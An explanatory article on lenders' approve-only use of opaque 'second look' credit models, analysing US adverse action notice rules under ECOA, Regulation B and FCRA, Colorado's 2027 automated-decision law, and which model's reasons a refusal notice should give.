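# Using opaque AI models only for approvals, where no explanation is required

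## What is approve-only use of an opaque model?

In approve-only use, an organisation lets a computer model grant requests but never refuse them. The clearest examples are in US consumer lending, where some lenders score every card or loan application with a conventional statistical model, then run a more complex model on the applicants they were about to turn down and approve some of them. The industry calls this a "second look". The complex model is often opaque, meaning that the lender cannot trace an individual output to specific, accurate reasons. US law requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit but not when they grant it, so approve-only use seems to give lenders a way to use models whose outputs nobody can fully explain.

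### From a score to a decision

A credit model takes data about an applicant, such as payment history and the share of available credit already in use, and produces a score that ranks the applicant by the likelihood of default, or failure to repay. FICO and VantageScore, two of the most widely used general scores in the US, run from 300 to 850, with higher scores meaning lower risk. The lender turns the score into a decision by setting a cut-off. FinRegLab, a nonprofit research centre, drew up its *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026) in discussion with several large banks. The framework gives the example of a lender that automatically approves applicants at 700 or above, rejects those below 600, and analyses the rest more closely.

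The lender chooses the cut-off as a business decision. FinRegLab's *The Use of Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2021) describes a process in which the model sorts applicants into risk tiers and the lender then chooses which tiers to approve, based on market conditions and its appetite for risk. Two lenders with the same model can therefore refuse different people. This also means that "approve-only" describes the lender's rule for using a model. A second-look model still gives some applicants low scores, but the lender has decided that those scores won't change its decision on an application.

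### What makes a model opaque

The conventional credit model is usually a logistic regression. It multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability of default. Developers use few inputs and try to avoid ones that are closely correlated. If the score is low, the lender can see which inputs lowered it and by how much.

Machine-learning models find predictive patterns in data with much less guidance from their developers, and they allow for more complex relationships between inputs and risk. FinRegLab's framework gives some examples. A recent missed payment on a rarely used card may signal much less risk than one on a card in constant use. Risk may rise gradually with debt relative to income up to some threshold, then sharply. People who use an average share of their available credit may be safer than both people near their limits and people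 who hardly borrow at all. In a model with hundreds of inputs that interact in this way, the effect of any one input depends on the values of others, so there may be no single answer to which input led to an applicant's denial.

Lenders try to get round this with post hoc explanations, in which a separate method estimates which inputs drove an output. Some methods change one input at a time and measure how far the score moves. Others fit a simpler model that imitates the complex one. FinRegLab's *AI FAQS* points out that these techniques reduce the original model to an approximation, which may not be trustworthy itself. The approximation is also hard to check, since a complete account of a complex model is often infeasible and testers have no known correct explanation to compare it with. FinRegLab's *Explainability and Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) instead altered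 the inputs that each tool had ranked as most important, and checked whether predictions moved more than when it altered random or closely related inputs. Some tools passed and others did not. The test concerned the models' overall behaviour, not the reasons for one person's refusal, but it suggests that opacity is a matter of degree and depends partly on the tools a lender has chosen.

Secrecy is a separate source of opacity. Many lenders, especially smaller ones, buy models from outside vendors, and FinRegLab found that vendors vary widely in what they will disclose. Some provide detailed reports on a model's structure and test results, while others withhold most of this as intellectual property. Pagaya, which runs second-look lending for other firms, uses technology that includes deep learning (neural networks with many layers) and protects it as a trade secret, according to its annual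 report for 2025 (*Form 10-K*). A lender whose vendor withholds these details may be unable to explain a model that its builder understands fairly well, and better mathematics would not solve that problem.

A model used to take a second look at declined applicants doesn't have to be complex or secret. Some lenders restrict the structure of their machine-learning models so that people can follow them more easily, and a lender could use such a model for the second look. The harder case, discussed here, is a lender that uses an opaque model because it will use the model only to approve people.

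### The two-model rule

With a primary model (the conventional one) and a second-look model, the procedure runs as follows:

1. The lender scores every application with the primary model and approves each applicant who reaches the primary cut-off.
2. It scores the declined applicants, and only them, with the second-look model.
3. It approves those who reach the cut-off on this second score.
4. For everyone else the original refusal stands.

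Let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be an applicant's scores on the primary and second-look models, with higher scores meaning lower risk, and let *c*₁ and *c*₂ be the corresponding cut-offs. The lender approves if *s*₁ ≥ *c*₁ **or** *s*₂ ≥ *c*₂, and refuses if *s*₁ < *c*₁ **and** *s*₂ < *c*₂. Before the lender added the second model, a primary score below *c*₁ was enough for a refusal. Now the lender refuses only the twice-declined applicants, who score below both cut-offs.

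As long as the primary cut-off stays where it was, everyone who would have got credit under the old system still gets it under the new one. If a lender made its first stage stricter, expecting the second look to approve the good applicants it rejected, it would refuse some people it used to approve.

The rule also does not change the lender's existing approvals. If the second-look model predicts repayment better than the primary model, it could presumably identify some applicants who pass the primary model but will not repay, but the lender never runs it on them. FinRegLab considers this a drawback of the design, and adds that lenders generally do not use second-look models to set interest rates more accurately either.

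Pagaya's main product follows the sequence closely. Lenders automatically send their rejected applications to the company's network, which assesses them for a possible approval. The company's filing also describes "Dual Look", in which the network assesses applications at the same time as the lender, and "First Look", in which it assesses selected groups of applications before the lender does. The order doesn't matter under an "or" rule, provided each assessment can only add approvals. So First Look would count as approve-only as long as the lender reviewed every application the network passed over and didn't hold the network's low score against the applicant.

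### Two kinds of error

A lender can make a false approval, granting credit to someone who then fails to repay, or a false denial, refusing credit to someone who would have repaid. The two-model rule can add people to the group who get credit but cannot remove anyone from it, so it cannot increase the number of false denials or reduce the number of false approvals.

Some invented figures show the trade. Suppose 1,000 people apply, of whom 800 would repay.

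| Group | Applicants | Would repay | Would default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved on the primary model | 600 | 570 | 30 |
| Second-look approvals | 100 | 85 | 15 |
| Twice-declined applicants | 300 | 145 | 155 |

With the primary model alone, the lender would have made 230 false denials and 30 false approvals. The second look cuts false denials to 145 and raises false approvals to 45. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm each type of error does, and the two types harm different people.

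The loss from a false approval falls first on whoever funded the loan, and also on the borrower, who is left with a debt they cannot pay and a damaged credit record. The funder may not be the lender whose name is on the approval. Pagaya arranges for investment funds and similar vehicles to acquire loans that its partner lenders originate, and their investors include pension funds and sovereign wealth funds. Pagaya's marketing page, *Our Product Platform*, offers lenders "zero-risk revenue growth" on the ground that the loans stay off the lender's balance sheet. This is a vendor's claim, and at most it describes the lender's own credit risk, because the risk of default has moved to the investors.

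A false denial mainly harms the applicant, who goes without credit or looks for it elsewhere, perhaps at a higher price. The lender forgoes some profit but has no direct way of knowing it, because a person who never received a loan cannot repay it or default on it. In the example above, the lender would eventually see all 45 of its false approvals and none of its 145 false denials. *How Costly is Noise?* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021) describes this as a standard difficulty in credit scoring, which analysts often handle by dropping rejected applicants from the data. The paper instead uses rejected applicants' credit reports to track how they did on other debts. Rejected applicants did default more often across products, so refusals reflected real risk on average, but that average gives little information about how many individual refusals were mistaken.

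### Three forms of approve-only use

The second look at declined applicants is one form of approve-only use. Two other forms also use the model only to approve people, but differ in what happens to those it does not approve.

In fast approval, an organisation lets a model approve the straightforward cases and sends the rest to human reviewers. Canada's immigration department, IRCC, has done this with visitor visas since 2018, starting with online applications from China and India and expanding to all other countries in 2022. According to IRCC's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing prepared for its minister, the models approve the eligibility portion of certain simple applications, and no automated system can refuse an application or recommend that an officer refuse it. The department trains officers not to treat the lack of an automatic approval as a reason to refuse. It also describes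 its models as explainable, so fast approval does not have to involve an opaque model.

The last form counts new data only when it helps. Fannie Mae, the government-sponsored company that buys mortgages from US lenders, has software called Desktop Underwriter that assesses mortgage applications. The software can search an applicant's bank statements or credit report for twelve months of regular rent payments of at least $300. A good record may improve the assessment. A gap does no harm because, according to Fannie Mae's *FAQs*, the software cannot distinguish a missed payment from one made in cash. Fannie Mae calls this a "positive-only change". In effect, the applicant gets the better of two assessments, one with the rent record and one without it. The restriction applies only to the rent record, so the model can still return an unfavourable result.

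An applicant who doesn't get fast approval is supposed to get a fresh judgment from a person. Someone without a usable rent record gets the same assessment they would have had anyway. A credit applicant who is declined twice is still refused, so the second look is probably the hardest of these designs to defend.

### The case for the design, and the doubt

Lenders' main argument is access to credit. Roughly a quarter of US adults have little or no conventional credit history, according to figures in FinRegLab's framework, and low-income people, younger adults and households of colour make up a disproportionate share of them. Conventional models assess such applicants poorly. Naimon and Stapleton, two lawyers who advise financial firms, write in *3 Ways To Limit Risks Of Black-Box AI In Financial Services* (2024) that many creditors adopt AI models to find reliable borrowers whom traditional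 scores would exclude. Hsu, then acting head of the federal agency that supervises national banks, described one case in a 2024 speech, *AI Tools, Weapons, and Accountability*. A bank's chief executive had told him that the bank's team analysed people it had denied a credit card and concluded that, by using an AI algorithm, it could safely lend to a significant portion of them. The obstacle was that the bank could not easily explain the algorithm's decisions. This was the bank's own analysis, which is weaker evidence than a record of loans made and repaid.

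Banks also value the second look because it lets them try a new model on a limited group while the primary model handles everyone else. Since they make no negative decisions with the new model, they run less risk of complaints and unexpected harm. FinRegLab advises them to plan in advance how they will monitor the model and when they will consider expanding its use. This is sensible because a trial without such a plan could easily become permanent.

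By 2021, lenders had told FinRegLab that uncertainty about how to give adequate reasons for refusals shaped, and sometimes discouraged, their adoption of machine learning. This problem appears to go away if the primary model accounts for every refusal and the opaque model only produces approvals. Applicants who receive a loan are also unlikely to ask why.

One objection is that a lender choosing which declined applicants to approve is also choosing which ones to leave refused. Suppose two people have the same failing score on the primary model, and the lender approves one after the second look but refuses the other. The opaque model accounts for the whole difference in their treatment, even though the lender would say it has never used that model to refuse anybody. Hsu framed the question for people who lose out under such an algorithm as "Why was I denied?", and asked whether wider access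 can make up for fairness that nobody can verify. A defender would reply that the second applicant was going to be refused anyway and has lost nothing. That is correct compared with the old system, but it does not answer an applicant who compares herself with the one who got the loan. Fast approval raises a similar objection. New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* reports on a study that describes automated sorting in the Canadian visa system as shaping outcomes long before an officer signs a refusal. If so, a rule against machine-made refusals constrains who issues the refusal more than what leads to it.

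## Which credit decisions must a US lender explain?

A US lender's duty to give reasons comes mainly from two federal statutes. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which prohibits discrimination in lending, requires lenders to give specific reasons for "adverse action", most often a refusal of credit. The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) requires further disclosures when the lender relied on a consumer report, usually a credit bureau's file on the applicant. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes Regulation B, the rule that implements ECOA, and an official commentary on how to apply it. Neither statute creates a general duty to explain lending decisions, so a lender that wants to use an opaque model needs to know which of its actions count as adverse.

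### Adverse action

Under Regulation B, a lender takes adverse action when it refuses to grant credit in substantially the amount or on substantially the terms the applicant requested. It also takes adverse action when it closes an existing account, refuses to raise a credit limit, or worsens an account's terms without doing the same to substantially all accounts of that class. An answer can be a denial whatever the lender calls it. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the commentary on notices, covers people who ask only whether they might prequalify for a mortgage. If the lender evaluates a person's information and says it would not approve them because of a past bankruptcy, it has denied an application and must send a notice.

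Once the lender has all the information it normally considers, it has 30 days to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must either give its reasons or tell the applicant of the right to request them. If it approves, it does not have to give reasons, and it can notify the applicant by handing over the card or the money.

The duty to explain depends on the lender's decision on the application, not on the result of each internal step. If the primary model declines an applicant but the second-look model approves them on the terms they asked for, the lender has granted the request. It therefore seems to owe no adverse action notice for the first result, and the borrower may never learn of it. A lender using only the primary model would have refused the same person and had to tell them why.

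### Specific, principal and accurate reasons

The reasons a lender gives for a refusal must be specific and must be the principal ones. The lender cannot just say that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. The CFPB does not set a required number of reasons, but it considers more than four unlikely to help the applicant.

The reasons must also "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender cannot leave out a principal factor because it looks odd. If the age of the applicant's car was a main reason for the refusal, the lender must disclose "age of automobile", even if the applicant can't see how that relates to repaying a loan. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. The law therefore requires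 an accurate list of the main factors, which falls well short of an account of how the model works.

The CFPB accepts several ways of choosing the principal factors behind a refusal based on a scoring system. In one, the lender calculates the average points on each factor for applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, then lists the factors on which the refused applicant fell furthest below those averages. Another method uses the averages for all applicants instead. The invented figures below are for someone who scored 160 points where the pass mark was 200.

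| Factor | Applicant's points | Average near the pass mark | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 70 | 75 | 5 | 100 | 30 |
| Share of available credit in use | 30 | 60 | 30 | 65 | 35 |
| Length of credit history | 25 | 35 | 10 | 40 | 15 |
| Recent credit enquiries | 35 | 32 | −3 | 35 | 0 |

Credit use ranks first under both methods. Length of credit history ranks second when the applicant is compared with people near the pass mark, and payment history ranks second when the comparison is with all applicants. The CFPB would accept either answer. So even with a simple scorecard, the "principal" reasons depend partly on the comparison group the lender chooses.

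Both methods also need a score that divides into points for each factor, which a logistic regression provides but an opaque model may not. The CFPB accepts any other method that produces substantially similar results. A lender could argue that its post hoc explanations qualify, but it would have trouble checking them.

FCRA also requires a lender that bases a refusal even partly on a consumer report to tell the applicant so. If the lender used a credit score, it must disclose the score and the key factors that lowered it, usually no more than four. These factors explain only the score, which may be just one part of the decision, and disclosing them does not satisfy ECOA. If the lender refused the application because the report showed unpaid debts, it must give the unpaid debts as the reason.

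### Approvals that still require a notice

When a lender offers less than the applicant asked for, such as $6,000 instead of $10,000, Regulation B treats the offer as a counteroffer. If the applicant accepts it or uses the credit, the lender has not taken adverse action and doesn't have to give reasons. If the applicant does neither, the lender has refused the original request and must explain why. It can send the reasons with the counteroffer instead of in a second notice later.

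Counteroffers could easily arise in second-look lending, because a lender may want to lend less to people its primary model declined. If the opaque model chooses the smaller amount, an applicant who rejects the offer may be entitled to reasons that the lender cannot supply. A fixed ceiling for all second-look approvals would be much easier to explain. Many credit card applicants do not request a particular limit or rate, so a low limit presumably gives them no counteroffer to reject.

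FCRA's risk-based pricing rules apply when a lender, based at least partly on a consumer report, grants credit on materially worse terms than the best terms available to a substantial proportion of its customers. The lender must tell the borrower that the report affected the terms, and how to get a free copy and check it for mistakes. If the lender used a credit score to set the terms, it must also disclose the score and the key factors behind it. Instead of working out which borrowers must get this notice, a lender can give every applicant a credit score disclosure.

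Second-look borrowers are obvious candidates for a risk-based pricing notice, since the primary model rated them as too risky to approve. But the notice mainly concerns their credit report, and the lender does not have to explain why the second-look model approved them. A lender that uses the second-look score to set the price may be an exception. FCRA defines a credit score broadly, as the output of a statistical tool that a lender uses to predict default, so the second-look score could count as one. The lender would then need the key factors behind it. This problem seems uncommon for now, since FinRegLab found that lenders generally do not use second-look models for pricing.

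| What the lender does | Must it give reasons under ECOA? | Other disclosures |
|---|---|---|
| Approves the request as made | No | None beyond the card or money, if the price is not materially worse |
| Approves at a materially worse price, using a consumer report | No, if the applicant takes the credit | Risk-based pricing notice, or a score disclosure to every applicant |
| Makes a counteroffer that the applicant accepts | No | As above, if the price is materially worse |
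| Makes a counteroffer that the applicant does not accept | Yes | FCRA disclosures if it used a consumer report |
| Refuses | Yes | FCRA disclosures if it used a consumer report |

If the lender cuts a second-look borrower's limit after granting credit, while leaving most other accounts unchanged, it has also taken adverse action and must explain the cut. A lender that wants to use its opaque model only for favourable decisions would therefore have to keep it out of account management as well as refusals.

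### The purposes of giving reasons

Congress added the notice requirement to ECOA in 1976. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), a guidance document on complex algorithms, lists the purposes that Congress and the courts have given for it. One is to deter discrimination. A federal appeals court reasoned in *Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corporation* (1983) that creditors who know they must explain their decisions will be discouraged from discriminating, and another appeals court adopted the argument in *Treadway v. Gateway Chevrolet Oldsmobile* (2004). The Senate committee that reported on the 1976 amendments also wanted the notices to educate consumers, so that refused applicants could improve their credit status, and to let applicants correct a lender's mistakes. Congress also expected the requirement to improve competition between lenders.

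The case for explaining approvals is weaker on most of these grounds. Someone refused a loan because another person's debt was wrongly listed in their file needs to find the error quickly, while someone who got the loan has less at stake. Explaining every approval would also create a lot of paperwork for borrowers with no complaint. This is a fair defence of the rule for ordinary approvals, but it fits second-look approvals less well. The same error may still be in the borrower's file when they next apply for credit, perhaps to a lender that gives no second look. It would help them to know that the primary model counted something against them, but the lender doesn't have to tell them once the second look ends in approval.

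Congress also meant explanations to help deter discrimination, but that depends on the lender's whole pattern of decisions, including approvals. A lender that uses an opaque model to reconsider declined applicants could approve those from one group more readily than equally reliable applicants from another. The people it approved would have no reason to complain, and those it refused would see only the reasons for their own refusals. ECOA's ban on discrimination covers "any aspect of a credit transaction", including approvals, although in 2026 the CFPB changed how Regulation B treats neutral policies with unequal effects. The lender is therefore still answerable for discrimination in its approvals, even though it doesn't have to explain them.

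### The CFPB's circulars and their withdrawal

In the 2022 circular, the CFPB concluded that lenders must give specific reasons for refusing credit even if their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately. In its view, ECOA and Regulation B do not permit a lender to use a complex algorithm if this prevents it from giving accurate reasons for adverse action. The CFPB would not accept a lender's lack of understanding of its own methods as a defence.

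The CFPB wrote in the circular that creditors who use complex algorithms "in any aspect of their credit decisions" must still disclose their principal reasons for adverse action. That phrase clearly covers a second-look model, so a lender could not put the model outside the circular merely by calling it an approval tool. But the requirement applies when a lender takes adverse action, and the phrase does not turn an approval into one, so it probably changed nothing for second-look approvals on the requested terms. It has more force for applicants the lender refuses after running both models.

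The CFPB also wrote in a footnote to the circular that lenders must be able to validate the accuracy of post hoc explanations, which are approximations, and that this may not be possible with less interpretable models. A lender that buys an explanation tool and copies the top four factors into its letters would also need evidence that those factors were the ones that mattered in the model it actually used.

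Regulation B comes with sample forms that list common reasons for refusing credit. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), the CFPB said that a lender using AI could not tick the nearest reason on the list unless it was accurate and specific. If an algorithm led to a refusal because of the applicant's profession, for example, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be enough, even if the lender believed that the profession predicted future income.

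The CFPB applied the same reasoning to existing accounts. If a lender cut someone's credit limit because of where they shopped, it would probably have to give more detail than "purchasing history", such as the type of shop or the goods purchased. In a 2008 complaint, the Federal Trade Commission alleged that the card company CompuCredit had limited credit lines partly because customers shopped at places such as pawn shops and night clubs. The CFPB argued that specific wording is especially important when the data are surprising, because the lender has no duty to explain how a factor relates to credit risk.

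In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew both circulars, along with dozens of other guidance documents. This removed its published interpretation of the law without changing the law itself. The circulars were general policy statements addressed to the agencies that enforce consumer finance law, and the CFPB itself said they imposed no legal requirements on lenders.

Most of the CFPB's lapsed guidance rested on rules that remain in force. ECOA still requires lenders to give specific reasons, and under Regulation B a failed score is not a sufficient reason. The commentary requires lenders to describe the factors they actually scored, and the notes to the sample forms forbid them to tick the closest listed reason if it is inaccurate. A lender that refuses people on the basis of a model it cannot explain accurately therefore breaks the rule with or without the 2022 circular. The examples about professions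 and shopping no longer stand as guidance, but a court could reach the same results from the regulation. State attorneys general and federal bank regulators can also enforce ECOA, as can applicants through private lawsuits.

The withdrawal probably matters most for post hoc explanations. The commentary's examples involve scorecards and human judgment, and it does not set out how to validate an approximation of a complex model. The footnote had made clear that the lender must be able to validate one. Without the footnote, a lender can more easily argue that a plausible approximation is accurate enough. The regulation requires accuracy, which counts against that argument, but it does not specify how much error is too much.

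### Colorado's law from 2027

Colorado will soon require lenders to disclose some automated decisions that they need not disclose under federal law. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) replaces a 2024 act that never took effect, and it applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. It covers technology that processes personal data to produce scores, predictions or other outputs for decisions about people, in lending and several other fields. The output must "materially influence" the decision, meaning that it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. The bill covers both explainable and opaque models, so a lender's primary and second-look models would normally both count.

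Before using such a model, the lender must clearly notify consumers that it does so. This applies to approvals too, because the act covers decisions about access to credit. A prominent public statement is enough, such as a link near the online application form, with instructions for getting more information. An applicant could learn from it that the lender uses automated scoring, but not that they were approved only because of a second model.

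California's rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that they let consumers ask how a system used their information to produce its output, and that they cover decisions to provide services as well as decisions to deny them. As written, the rules come closer to a right to an explanation of an approval. But they apply only when a business decides without meaningful human involvement, and California's privacy law exempts personal information covered by the main federal financial privacy statute, so they may have little effect on ordinary loan applications.

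In Colorado, the lender owes a fuller disclosure only after an "adverse outcome", which includes refusals and some approvals on worse terms. Those terms must be materially less favourable than the terms offered to similarly situated consumers, and reasonably likely to limit, delay or effectively deny access to credit, or to alter it fundamentally. A slightly higher interest rate would probably not meet this test, but a rate so high that the borrower could hardly use the loan might. The right comparison group for a second-look borrower is unclear. Other second-look borrowers may all pay the same high rate, and borrowers who passed the primary model may not count as similarly situated.

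Within 30 days of an adverse outcome, the lender must describe the decision and the model's role in it in plain language. It must also explain how to find out which system it used and where the data came from, and how to correct errors or request human review. The act does not expressly require reasons for the outcome, but its definition of human review comes close to requiring them, because the reviewer must have enough information to understand the principal factors behind the model's output. A lender with an opaque model might be unable to provide this information, but it owes the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable" and might try to rely on that limit.

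The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would add an express duty for lenders to state the principal reasons for an adverse outcome specifically and accurately. A lender that could not explain why the model had influenced the decision would not comply. The CFPB took a similar position in 2022 and later withdrew it, but Colorado would put it in a binding rule.

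Lenders could often comply more easily, because the act allows a federal notice to serve as the Colorado disclosure if it also meets Colorado's requirements. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft applies this to both ECOA adverse action notices and risk-based pricing notices. The lender would have to add information about the system, its data sources and the consumer's rights, but the draft does not list the principal reasons among these additions. This makes little difference to refusals, because ECOA already requires reasons for them. A second-look borrower charged a very high rate could be worse off, because the lender could apparently send a risk-based pricing notice with the additions and never explain what the model had contributed. That reading is open to doubt, since the act itself makes no such exception for the description of the model's role.

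The rules were still in draft in late October 2026. The department issued a revised version on 6 October and held a public hearing on 26 October. The Colorado Attorney General's office must adopt rules before the act takes effect, according to its *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least a year between the final rules and the first obligations. The department had offered only to concentrate at first on "egregious and intentional violations". Consumers cannot sue under the act, and only the attorney general can enforce its disclosure duties. Until 2030, the office must usually give a business 60 days to correct a violation that can be corrected.

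Crenshaw also objected to the October draft's presumption that a model's output influenced a decision if the output concerned the individual, the decision-maker reviewed it and it was consistent with the outcome. This presumption could affect twice-declined applicants. Crenshaw argued that it confuses correlation with causation, because a human reviewer may independently reach the same conclusion as the model. That is a reasonable worry about human review, but it doesn't fit the two-model rule well. A high second score would have reversed the refusal, so a low one helps determine the outcome even if no person looks at it. A Colorado lender would therefore probably have to disclose that the second-look model played a part in the refusal, whichever model supplied the reasons in its federal notice.

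## Whose reasons go in the notice when both models say no?

A lender that turns an applicant down on both models has refused credit, so it must give its principal reasons. Neither ECOA nor Regulation B specifies which model the reasons should come from. If the primary model's reasons are enough, the lender never has to explain the opaque model. If the notice must also cover the opaque model's second look, the lender has to give specific and accurate reasons from that model too, even though it chose the model partly because it expected not to have to explain it.

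FinRegLab reports in its 2026 framework that many lenders leave the second-look model out of the notice, reasoning that it is irrelevant because the primary model made the negative decision. Others give only the reasons the applicant failed the second look. A lender could build a combined system that measures each factor's effect across both models, but lenders rarely use such systems because they are so complicated to calibrate.

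### An applicant with two problems

Suppose a lender's primary model gives an applicant 590 points, below its cut-off of 620, mainly because her oldest credit account is only 14 months old. The lender then runs a cash-flow model, which looks at bank account records instead of past debts. She scores 44 where the cut-off is 50, mainly because of four overdrafts in the past six months. With a longer credit history she would have scored 630 on the primary model, and without the overdrafts she would have scored 56 on the cash-flow model. (All these figures are invented.)

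| | Four overdrafts | No overdrafts |
|---|---|---|
| **Short credit history** | Refused | Approved on the second look |
| **Longer credit history** | Approved on the primary model | Approved on the primary model |

She needed to pass only one model, so she would have got the loan if either problem had been absent and everything else had stayed the same. Each problem is therefore a cause of the refusal in the ordinary sense.

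Lenders that leave the second model out of the notice are instead asking what would have happened if they had never run it. They would still have refused her, so the second look seems to have done her no harm. But by the same test, the primary model did her no harm either, because a lender that had only the cash-flow model would also have refused her for the overdrafts. The test therefore implies that neither model contributed to the refusal, which can't be right. The order of the models makes no difference to who gets credit under the two-model rule, so it doesn't help to reply that the primary model came first and the second look was an extra.

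### Regulation B's rule for combined systems

The closest official guidance is comment 9(b)(2)-7 in the CFPB's commentary. It covers lenders that combine credit scoring with a "judgmental" assessment, typically a loan officer's review of the file. The reasons must come from the component the applicant failed, which works out as follows when scoring comes first:

| Result of the scoring | Result of the review | Source of the reasons |
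|---|---|---|
| Fails, and the lender refuses on the score | No review | Scoring only |
| Passes | Refused | Review only |
| Falls in a "gray band" | Refused | Both |

A gray band is a range of scores in which the lender neither approves nor refuses an application but refers it for review. The Federal Reserve Board's *Equal Credit Opportunity* (2003), which amended Regulation B when the Board still wrote that regulation, calls for reasons from both the scoring and the review if the lender then refuses the application. Several commenters had complained that this contradicted the basic rule. The Board answered that the two provisions cover different situations. A lender gives only the scoring reasons when it automatically refuses an application on its score without forwarding it for review. In a gray-band case, adding the scoring reasons would help applicants learn why their score did not pass.

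The comment does not cover one scoring model followed by another, so lenders have to argue by analogy. The argument for giving only the primary model's reasons is that the applicant scored below the lender's own cut-off for that model. A gray band is for scores that neither pass nor fail, and 590 clearly fails a cut-off of 620.

The argument for giving both sets of reasons is that the lender refuses nobody on the primary score alone. In this system, a score below 620 leads to another assessment, just as a gray-band score does, so the gray band in effect runs from the bottom of the scale to the lender's cut-off. The lender therefore doesn't meet the Board's condition that the application goes no further. Even if the applicant did "fail" the primary model, she also failed the cash-flow model, so the basic rule would still seem to call for reasons from both.

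This second argument seems stronger, although it applies a comment that was written for a different arrangement. A notice that gives only the second-look reasons has the least support, because the comment lets a lender leave out the first stage's reasons only when the applicant passed that stage.

The comment may apply more directly to some second-look models. According to BankersOnline's *Credit Scoring Systems Under Reg B* (2004), a compliance answer for bankers, a scoring system that does not meet the regulation's test counts as judgmental. A lender whose second-look model failed the test would therefore be combining a scoring component with a judgmental one, as the comment describes. A lender with a properly validated model would then have less guidance than a lender with a poor one. That odd result is a reason to treat both the same way.

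The CFPB's rule on applications that go to several creditors through a third party also supports giving both sets of reasons. A joint notice that states reasons must give the primary reasons each creditor relied on and show whose they are. A firm that runs second looks for other lenders could count as a creditor, depending on how far it takes part in individual decisions. If so, an applicant could learn both sets of reasons when two firms refuse her, but might learn only one set when two models at the same bank do. Her right to an explanation probably shouldn't depend on which company owns the second model.

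A lender can give both sets of reasons without the complicated blend that lenders avoid. A blend has to rank every factor on a common scale to judge, for example, whether a short credit history mattered more than the overdrafts. The gray-band rule only requires reasons from each component. BankersOnline's *ACTION AUDIT*, compliance guidance from 2003, advises lenders to take one or more reasons from the score and one or more from the review. If the same weakness counted in both, a single entry can cover it. A second-look lender could do the same with its two models. It would still have to divide a list of about four reasons between them, but this is much easier than calibrating a joint model.

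### The comparison with automatic cut-offs

Lenders that give only the primary model's reasons compare the second look with an automatic cut-off. Some lenders refuse anyone with a recent bankruptcy or a credit score below a set minimum before running the application through their own underwriting model. They then give the bankruptcy or the credit score factors in the notice and leave out the underwriting model's criteria, because they could not have changed the result.

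Comment 9(b)(2)-8 requires a lender that refuses an application because of an automatic-denial factor, such as a bankruptcy or the applicant being a minor, to disclose that specific factor. An applicant refused because of a recent bankruptcy needs to know that the bankruptcy was the reason. Advice about overdrafts wouldn't help her, since she could clear them all and still be refused.

The comparison does not hold for applicants who get a second look. A bankruptcy rule is enough by itself to produce a refusal, but a low primary score is not, because a good enough second score reverses the refusal. In the example, the lender would have approved the applicant if she had had no overdrafts, so the cash-flow criteria could have changed the result, whereas the underwriting criteria could not have done so in the bankruptcy case. According to FinRegLab, the lenders that give second-look reasons draw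 a similar distinction, because they have actually applied the second model to the applicant.

The comparison does work for people the lender never sends to the second look. If the lender excludes anyone with a bankruptcy in the past two years from both models, it should give the bankruptcy as the reason. A lender may therefore need different notices for two people who fail the primary model with the same score, if only one of them was eligible for the second look.

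### The notice under each reading

Regulation B's sample reasons, which FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) reproduces, include "Limited credit experience", which fits the applicant's short history. None of them fits overdrafts at another bank, so the lender would have to use the line marked "Other" and write its own description. A notice with only the primary model's reasons might read:

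> We are unable to approve your application. Our principal reason is: limited credit experience.

The applicant could check her credit report for missing accounts, keep her existing account in good order and wait. These steps could also help her with other lenders, since many of them use conventional models. But she can't make her credit history age faster, and nothing in the notice would prompt her to look at her bank account. *ACTION AUDIT* warns that applicants are likely to assume that anything the notice leaves out was not a weakness. If the overdrafts came from a bank's mistake, or from somebody else's account, she would have no reason to look for the error that led to her rejection.

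A notice with only the second-look reasons might read:

> We are unable to approve your application. Our principal reason is: overdrafts on your bank account in the past six months.

She could now dispute any overdraft that wasn't hers, or avoid further ones and reapply within months. But she would not learn that her credit history was also too short. If she cleared the overdrafts and then applied to a lender with no second look, she might be surprised by another refusal.

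A notice with both sets of reasons would read:

> We cannot approve your application. Our principal reasons are limited credit experience and overdrafts on your bank account in the past six months.

This is the most useful of the three, because it lets her check both records and work on the problem she can fix sooner. It could still mislead her, since most people would assume from the list that they had to fix both problems, when fixing either would be enough. The lender could add: "We assess applications in two ways, and you need to pass only one." Regulation B does not require such a sentence. FinRegLab's 2023 analysis describes the opposite difficulty within a single model, where late mortgage payments are much more worrying if the loan is large. A notice that lists the payments and the balance separately may not convey that the combination led to the refusal.

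Both notices that mention overdrafts assume the lender can tell that overdrafts caused the low second score. If the second model is opaque, the lender may not be able to tell, and the primary-only notice may be the only one it can honestly write. This gives lenders a strong incentive to prefer the reading under which that notice is enough, although it doesn't prove the reading wrong. They can also argue that if they had to explain the second look, some would drop it, and applicants it would have approved would get no credit. That is a reason for Congress or the CFPB to consider an exception, but it has little bearing on whether the notice a lender sends today is complete.

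A lender that leaves the second-look model's reasons out of its notices may also lose some information. Some banks monitor how often each reason appears in their notices, because a sudden shift can mean that the applicants or the model's performance have changed. FinRegLab adds that the same data can show how two models assess the same pool of applicants differently. A lender that never generates reasons from its second-look model cannot check it this way, even though it is the model the lender understands least.

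### What courts and regulators have decided

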